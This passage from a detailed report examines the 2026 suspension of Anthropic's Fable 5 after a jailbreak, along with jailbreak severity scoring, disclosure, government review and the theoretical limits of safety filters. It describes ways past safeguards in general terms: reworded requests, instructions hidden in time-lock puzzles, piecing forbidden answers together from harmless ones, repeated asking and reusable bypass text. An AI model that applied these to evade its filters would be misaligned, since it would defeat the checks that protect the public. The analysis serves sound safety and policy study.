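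Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the shutdown, with a new classifier to block the reported technique.

### The government's concern

The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation in a social media post the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario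 Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon.

This argument depends on what the underlying model can do. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's abilities, it would hardly matter that Amazon's examples were simple.

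Officials may have had other reasons as well, and the jailbreak may have given some of them an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had suffered after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos.

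The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export order. But Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, relays an Axios report that Anthropic may have made matters worse by choosing an outside reviewer whom officials considered a "radical Democrat". A reviewer's politics have no bearing on how dangerous a jailbreak is, so the remark makes it harder to believe the decision was purely technical.

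### The case for leaving Fable 5 on the market

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the jailbreak technique identify a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. In its later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do this, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

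Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one. The history of other models supports this. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that in April UK AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak, but GPT-5.5 was still available when the government acted against Fable 5.

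The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but it is less informative about what else the technique could do. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, says the researchers used code with published vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Neither tests the rare ability that made Mythos alarming. The blogger thezvi proposed a better experiment in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. It would use valuable, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who didn't know where to look would attack the software with a jailbroken Fable 5, and the result would be compared with attempts using the weaker models. Anthropic's published comparison did not include such a test.

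Anthropic also somewhat understated the behaviour when it called it routine defensive work. In July it published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, which includes developing exploits. The safeguards were therefore meant to stop output like the demonstration, even if a much weaker model could have written it.

Moussouris saw the requests as legitimate defensive work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that a model unable to answer them would be worse at repairing software. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, whose 2013 rules on "intrusion software" were so broad that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. She thought the Fable 5 order would hinder defenders in the same way, while not covering foreign and open-weight models.

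She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. The second prediction held up better than the first. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure doesn't measure how well it handles rewordings. The classifier also produces more false positives for programmers.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They said that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the jailbreak, though it is strong evidence that defenders wanted the model back.

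Anthropic had a lot to gain if people saw the jailbreak as minor. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying her, but Anthropic chose her, and her firm helps organisations deal with vulnerabilities. Amazon's interest is less clear. GeekWire reports that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to add up to $20 billion, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes its warning more credible, although Amazon also sells its own AI models.

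### When a suspension is worth the cost

Taking a model offline stops honest users as well as attackers. Suppose there is a probability p that a reported jailbreak unlocks a dangerous ability. If it does, attackers cause extra harm worth H a day, beyond what they could do with other tools. Honest users lose V for each day the model is offline. Suspending the model is then better than doing nothing if

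p × H > V

A targeted fix costs honest users a smaller amount, v, but leaves a fraction r of the harm. It is better than a suspension if

v + r × p × H < V

For example, suppose H is $1 billion a day, V is $10 million, v is $1 million, and the fix leaves 10% of the harm. The best choice is then to leave the model alone if p is below about 0.1%, apply the fix if p is between 0.1% and 9%, and suspend the model if p is above 9%. If no fix is ready, suspension is worth its cost once p passes 1%.

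So if a model is dangerous enough, a government can reasonably act before it is sure. But suspending the model on thin evidence is only sensible if somebody tests that evidence quickly, because honest users lose another V each day. A pause of a few days in June would have been easy to defend. Nearly 19 days is much harder to justify on the public evidence, since people could run Amazon's examples on other models, though officials may have known something they did not disclose.

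In this case V included some security work. The order cut off the companies that were using Mythos to find and patch flaws in important software. As thezvi pointed out, it also ended access to the models for UK AISI, one of the main groups testing Anthropic's safeguards.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger because it restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that weren't designed for models accessed through an API. He also saw possible conflicts with constitutional protection of speech, which courts have applied to published code. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised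 AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

There are still reasons to let the state stop a release. A developer earns the revenue from a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if its safeguards fail, so the developer has a reason to underestimate p and H. Intelligence agencies may also know about attackers the developer hasn't noticed. A suspension is reversible if the model runs only on the company's servers. Anthropic said in its protest that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

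The objection to the June order is that no such process existed. One person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would be afraid to cross the White House. Without published criteria, officials can halt a model because they dislike the company that makes it, and a company that wants to comply can't tell what it has to do.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

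In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that would let companies and governments describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. It had worked on the draft with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Other available tools can do the same |
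| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work, on the first or second try | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Call the scores g, b, w and d, in the order of the table. The total is

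S = g + b + w + d

and it places the jailbreak in one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If g is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack.

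Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, which helps explain why it adds the scores. If every extra point multiplies the danger by the same factor k, the combined danger is proportional to

k^g × k^b × k^w × k^d = k^(g + b + w + d)

so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. The weakness is that a point counts equally on every axis. A jailbreak with 1 point for capability gain and 3 on the other axes gets the same total as one with 3 points for capability gain and 1 elsewhere. The first could be a well-known trick that saves a novice some time, and the second a closely held method that speeds up experts.

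Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. Allowing increases guards against underrating an unusual jailbreak, as long as the assessor has already credited it with some capability gain.

### Two worked examples

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do by jailbreaking it. The jailbreak therefore scores zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring and makes it CJS-0.

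The other three scores would have been higher. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, so it had some breadth. The rewording took no skill, but the researchers had to do several later steps by hand, which would lower the ease score. Discoverability would have reached its maximum once Moussouris described the method on her company's website. If Sacks was right that the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, capability gain would also be at or near its maximum of 4, and the jailbreak would probably be rated high or critical. The whole disagreement between Anthropic and the government is therefore about the capability gain score, and settling it would require an experiment like the one thezvi proposed.

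Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, capability gain would have been high. Breadth would have been zero if the technique found only this flaw, but assessors could have raised the level because the software was in use almost everywhere. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 even though the model had done the same thing.

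### Problems with the baseline

It makes sense for the Log4Shell score to fall, since an attacker today gains nothing from a model that finds that flaw. A falling score is less reassuring if it falls because attackers have more tools. When a second company releases a model that can find previously unknown flaws, a jailbreak of the first model gets a lower severity score, but the public is no safer.

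Comparing a jailbroken model with existing tools can also become circular. Suppose two models are equally capable, and somebody can jailbreak each of them into writing the same new malware. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can report a capability gain of zero and neither has to do anything, even though fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. Anthropic avoided this problem for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because it said other models found them without a bypass. A final version of the scale should let companies count another model's abilities only if they don't require a bypass.

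The result also depends on who tries the other tools and how hard they try. An expert who already knows where a flaw is can often get a weak model to find it, but an attacker without that knowledge might not. The assessor should therefore give the weaker model no more help than a real attacker could, because extra help can make almost any jailbreak look harmless.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams used CVSS scores for years to decide what to repair first, but the scores don't reflect whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. One study found that relying on severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random, and the US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on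 CVSS. Anthropic's four axes have a similar gap. A jailbreak could get the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers, where it is much more dangerous.

### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), the safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers already have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attacks. They support a shared scale but want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish statistics. Until one exists, they suggest letting researchers appeal to an outside expert. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so he knows the problem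 first-hand and might also benefit from a larger role for outside testers.

Jailbreak reporting is haphazard. Barton-Cooper says he sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. In June, Amazon could reach both Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary, but an independent researcher with a more serious finding might not be able to reach either.

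CNAS proposes giving the job to the government. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would reproduce each reported attack, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. This would have answered the most important question about Fable 5 as part of the process. CNAS would also assess "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for one message, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Anthropic's draft does not include depth as a separate axis.

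A government agency can compel a company to act, but in June the government was in a legal fight with the company it was judging. An independent clearinghouse would be easier to trust but could not order a suspension. It would probably be best for independent testers to score the jailbreak and publish their reasons, and for officials to decide how to respond under a law that companies can challenge in court.

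Neither scale links a score to a decision to withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to devastate power grids or banks. CNAS lists responses that range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, but doesn't specify the score at which each applies. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft.

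### Approval before release

After June, the government moved towards examining models before the public could use them. It already had a basis for this in an executive order on government review of powerful models, which President Trump had signed a week before Fable 5's launch. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the order set a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Sacks was among those who had objected to the longer period.

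OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first prominent case. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the request reportedly arose from the same kind of cybersecurity concerns as the Fable 5 order. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including security staff. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

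A staged release has a clear advantage over a recall, since nobody has yet built their work around a model they can't use. The 13-day delay made OpenAI's customers wait but didn't interrupt their work. However, it didn't guarantee that the model would resist jailbreaks. By early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In terms of breadth, that finding is more serious than Amazon's.

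When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Commerce Secretary's letter reportedly says the company also agreed to collaborate on future releases. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies on 4 August to discuss reviews before launch, and that there was no plan to publish the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the result as a voluntary framework. A company that can't see the criteria is not much better off than Anthropic was in June, though it might be sensible to keep test questions secret.

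On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal teams to monitor their models' safety and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports no penalty for missing the December deadline. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

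Outside auditors could help with the problem of companies grading jailbreaks of their own models, if the auditors see the original reports and can rerun the tests. But the companies will hire them, and auditors need an agreed standard before they can say that a safeguard is too weak.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum number of hours that a model must resist them.

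The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. The AI Office can first hold a structured discussion with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. A company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process is closer to the statutory one Anthropic asked for than anything the US government used in June, but the Commission would still have to decide for itself how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal.

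## Is a perfect filter possible in principle?

The EU's code of practice calls for robust safeguards rather than perfect ones. A perfect filter would have to block every harmful exchange and pass every harmless one. A filter could do either alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. Doing both may be impossible because honest and malicious people can send identical requests, harmless answers can add up to a harmful one, and a filter usually has much less computing power than the model it guards.

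### The same words from two people

Suppose Ana wants to remind her colleagues of a deadline, and Ben wants to steal their passwords. Each asks a chatbot for a short, polite email saying that a form is due today and asking the reader to open the attachment. If the filter's decision is based only on the words of their requests, it must either allow both or block both.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to make this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil. The malicious part of a phishing attack is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never receives. The model could be sure of refusing every phishing email only if it refused to write any emails.

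Blocking at random doesn't help. If a share m of the people who send a request are malicious, and the filter blocks the request with probability b, its error rate is

error = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)b

The lowest possible error is m or 1 − m, whichever is smaller, and the filter achieves it by always passing or always blocking the request. Better analysis of the wording cannot lower this error. As with other false positives, whether to pass or block then depends on how much harm the malicious senders would do.

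This limit matters most when a request has many honest and many dangerous uses. It hardly matters when nearly everyone who sends the request is malicious, or when the output is harmful whoever asks for it, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, fairly objects that some safety measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

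Reliable information about the user can reduce the error. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about viruses and ten of them mean harm. If 600 of the honest people and one of the malicious ones hold a biosafety certificate, a filter that answers only certificate holders stops nine of the ten and refuses 390 honest people. A filter without that information would have to refuse all 990 honest people to stop all ten malicious ones.

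The information a filter relies on has to be hard to fake. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that today's filters infer who is asking mostly from what the user types, which an attacker can make up. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of requests with the same task but different stated intents, and found that the models behaved inconsistently, sometimes reversing their answer after a minor rewording. Even a consistent model would still be relying on what the user says about their intent.

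Wybitul proposes identity checks, which can cost under $2 per user, and professional certificates for the riskiest topics. He estimates that requiring a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But a certificate of training doesn't show what its holder intends. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy prohibits dual-use work on grounds such as malicious intent and missing authorisation, and the company can verify authorisation much more easily than intent. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that the identification it asks for is not expected to prevent all misuse.

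A developer can also avoid a strict choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge how harmful its answer would be rather than what the user intends. In response to a dual-use question, the model may give a general answer that leaves out the details needed to act on it. GPT-5 was safer than the earlier o3 on such questions, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful overall. This is a better compromise, but two people who send the same words still get the same kind of answer, so an honest expert who needs the details doesn't get them.

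### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose a company refuses to reveal anyone's salary but will give the total payroll for any group of employees. Someone who asks for the total for ten people, then for nine of them, can subtract to find the tenth person's salary, even though neither answer breaks the company's rule.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made the same argument about language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). Someone who knows how the parts of a forbidden answer fit together can ask for each part in a separate conversation. A filter that checks each conversation in isolation has no basis for blocking any of them.

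The argument becomes absurd if taken to an extreme. Every forbidden text is made of letters, so a filter that blocked every possible part would have to ban the alphabet, even though anyone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the practical risk depends on the case.

It therefore makes sense to measure how much the answers add to what the person already knew. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this quantity impermissible information leakage. If someone gives the correct forbidden answer a probability of p₀ before using the model and p₁ afterwards, then

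leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

Someone who goes from 10% to 90% confidence in an answer gains about 2.9 bits. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but it adds only 0.03 bits because the person still has little idea of the answer.

A developer could then try to limit the total leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε bits, and the answers are independent in the sense the theorem requires, k answers leak at most kε bits. Otherwise, the limit includes an extra term for the dependence between answers. To keep the total to at most 1 bit over 100 independent answers, the developer would have to limit each one to 0.01 bits.

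The researchers describe a simple way to do this, which is to return the model's answer with probability

t = ε / (largest possible leakage from one answer)

and otherwise return nothing. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 bits, t is 2%. The guarantee holds, but honest users also get only 2% of the model's usefulness on the questions it covers.

More selective filters can do better, but Glukhov and colleagues proved that any filter with such a guarantee also limits what honest users can learn. The limit is tightest for people whose questions are closely related to the forbidden one. The filter could withhold most of what a virologist wanted to know, even if it might withhold nothing from someone asking for a cooking recipe.

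This result doesn't show that a novice can assemble a weapon from harmless answers. He would still need to know what to ask and how to combine the answers, and a developer that hosts the model can look for related questions across conversations. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that links requests over time, even when it can't tell which user sent them. It places each request in a mathematical space where similar intents lie close together, and it proves an upper limit on how many related requests can stay below its alarm threshold:

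n ≤ (2R / r)^d

Here R is the size of the region around the harmful goal, r is the minimum distance between requests that avoid the alarm, and d is the number of dimensions. The limit's usefulness depends on these values. If R equals r and d is 10, it allows up to 1,024 requests. Some attacks also evaded the defence in tests.

### Behaviours that training weakens but does not remove

A theorem about refusal training suggests that users can bring back suppressed behaviour with surprisingly little text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

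P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Training makes α, the weight of the bad part P₋, very small. By the theorem, if α is above zero and the two parts' outputs differ enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

The reason is that the model adjusts to the text it has read. Each sentence typical of the bad part makes that part a more likely source of what comes next. If β measures how differently the two parts write, n such sentences multiply the odds in favour of the bad part by roughly e^(βn), so the odds become even at about

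n = ln(1/α) / β

If α is two in a billion and β is 10, two sentences are enough. Training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence, and showing the user only the best-behaved of 100 generated answers would add less than half a sentence. The starting values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 with a harmless trait, agreeableness. Since they couldn't extract the bad part of the model, they trained a second copy to be disagreeable and used text it wrote to prompt the original. They estimated that about three sentences would change the original model's behavior, and it did change at around that length.

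The theorem assumes that a model behaves like such a mixture, which is plausible but unproven. It doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely. It also covers only the model, so a separate classifier could still block the prompt or the answer. And changing a model's attitude doesn't guarantee accurate help with a weapon, as the jailbreak tax showed for older models.

### Filters weaker than the model

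A separate filter is limited in a different way, by its size. Developers want filters to use much less compute than the model, so the model can do computations that the filter can't. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this gap can make perfect filtering impossible. Informally, for any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, there is a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones.

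The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once. A prompt can then contain a message inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says the result should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem is narrower and shows only that some models can't be protected by a weak filter. The researchers' example is a model specially built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. The 2026 version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, acknowledges that this behaviour may seem contrived.

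The problem is still worth taking seriously for two reasons. First, an outside body that wants to filter a model it can't inspect needs a filter that works whatever the model is like. Second, security flaws that look artificial sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. People had regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine also describes a follow-up study in which several commercial chatbots answered disguised requests that their filters could not decode.

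The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probes have this access, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and in principle they could detect a hidden request once the model had decoded it. But access to internals doesn't guarantee a perfect filter. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes another defence that uses internal states, and explains that the defence can't offer a worst-case guarantee because its training data are finite and a state that looks safe partway through the model can still lead to unsafe text.

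Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes beyond what they proved, though a filter with more computing power would be harder to fool in this way. Their proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. Whether public-key encryption is fundamentally secure is a related open question, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. If time-lock puzzles turned out not to exist, the proof would fail, but existing filters would be no better.

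Filtering answers has limits as well. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) show that if a model can write in any code the user chooses, a filter that reads only the answer can't determine whether innocent text stands for something forbidden, so it would have to block everything or nothing. This argument doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Ball and colleagues show a stronger result, that even a filter with more computing power than the model can miss harmful answers, but it concerns harm that takes still more computation to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

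### Rules that no algorithm can apply

No filter can apply some rules perfectly, however much computing power it has. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proved that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter for its outputs exists exactly when the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks the rule.

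A perfect filter is possible for a ban on a list of phrases, but not for a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action, because no algorithm can work out in advance what every possible program will do. A filter that blocks every text forbidden by the second rule must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Despite the theorem, a perfect filter exists in principle for any real model. Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts, and the filter could be an enormous table with a verdict for each one. The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a filter makes mistakes in ordinary use. For any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text less often than that. The theorem shows only that no general method can build such filters.

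A low average error rate doesn't protect against an attacker, though, because he chooses the cases where the filter fails. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected loss each time someone uses the model:

loss per use ≥ a × s × H

where a is the chance that the user is an attacker, s his chance of success and H the damage he then causes. If one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time and causes $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is at least $100 per use, even if the filter never makes a mistake with anyone else.

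Perfect control is sometimes possible over actions even when it isn't possible over text. No one can predict for every program whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can block the deletion when the program attempts it. A developer can control an AI agent in the same way if the developer can list the forbidden actions, observe every action and block each forbidden one in time. This doesn't work when the harm comes from advice, because people act on the advice outside the developer's control.

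### Is software security a fair comparison?

In the 1980s, Cohen showed that no algorithm can correctly identify every computer virus, as Amer and colleagues note, but antivirus software is still useful. Security specialists often can't solve a problem completely, so they try to make attacks harder, detect them early and limit the damage. Glukhov and colleagues recommended the same approach for language models in 2023, with access controls and monitoring of users alongside filters. An impossibility theorem can prove that a hole exists without showing how long an attacker will take to find it.

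The comparison with encryption is less reassuring. An attacker can break many codes by trying every key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the work, so a designer can make the search hopelessly long. Developers have no similar way to set how much work a jailbreak takes. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, a thousandfold improvement in training adds less than a sentence to the prompt an attacker needs. A short prompt may still be hard to find, and expert testers do take longer to find one than they used to. But those times depend on the methods people have tried so far, and a new method could be much faster.

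Software flaws are also usually easier than jailbreaks to fix without side effects. If a program crashes when someone enters a name longer than 100 characters, a programmer can add a length check, and shorter names will work as before. The weakness behind a jailbreak is usually spread across millions or billions of learned numbers. The developer fixes it by training on more examples or blocking more requests, and either can change how the system treats other users, as Anthropic's fix for the Amazon technique did.

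Programmers can sometimes go further and prove that software meets its specification, as they have for the core of an operating system. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tried this kind of proof on filters. The researchers trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, then checked mathematically whether each would catch everything in regions that represented harmful content. None of them did. A proof also needs an exact definition of what the filter should block, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful".

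Email filtering is a closer comparison. Spam and phishing filters also judge text written by people who are trying to fool them, and they sometimes block legitimate messages and let malicious ones through. AI Snake Oil notes that email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses have become quite good over two decades. Their success is encouraging for common fraud, where a filter can miss some attempts and still prevent most of the harm, but much less so for biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic. Amer and colleagues sensibly recommend that a rule state how many errors it tolerates, in what kind of use and against which attacker.

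## What is the control worth when other models are available?

A filter that stops most misuse of one model prevents little harm if attackers can easily get the same help from another. An attacker refused by one model will probably try several, as FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected of the capable models available. By late 2026, these included open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones.

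### The cheapest model that can do the job

Suppose an attacker needs a particular capability k, such as writing a certain kind of attack program. The cost to him is

C(k) = min (J_i + R_i), over every model i that he can reach and that has k

where J_i is the cost of getting past model i's safeguards and R_i the cost of running it. Better safeguards on one model raise C(k) only if that model was the cheapest option, and only up to the price of the next cheapest.

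For example, suppose it costs $20,000 to find a working jailbreak for model A and $100 for model B, and that running either model costs almost nothing. At first only A can write the program. If 50 people would pay $100 for it but only two of them would pay $20,000, A's safeguards stop the other 48. Six months later, B's developer releases a version that can write the program too. All 50 people can now get it for $100, although A's safeguards haven't weakened, and doubling the cost of jailbreaking A would stop none of them.

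If A's developer has since released a better model with equally strong safeguards, misusing that model's new abilities still costs $20,000. So safeguards on a leading model protect against misuse of the abilities that poorly defended models lack. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed price differences as large as those in the example.

In practice, attackers don't always know which model is easiest to misuse, and most of the criminals in the forum study used familiar commercial products. Attackers can also combine models, using the most capable one for steps that look harmless and a weaker one for whatever the first refuses. The reseller in Anthropic's chikungunya case already forwarded refused requests to another company's model.

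### Why safeguards on open-weight models fail

J_i is often close to zero for an open-weight model because anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals out, as the fine-tuning experiment on Llama-2 showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites the argument that safety training is often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps.

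Someone running the model on his own computer can also leave out the filters, and the developer can't monitor or ban him. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak keeps working on those copies indefinitely.

Many attackers wouldn't need to retrain anything. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. *A few lines of text bypass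 Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but that its refusal rate collapsed once FAR.AI's testers added a short, reusable piece of text.

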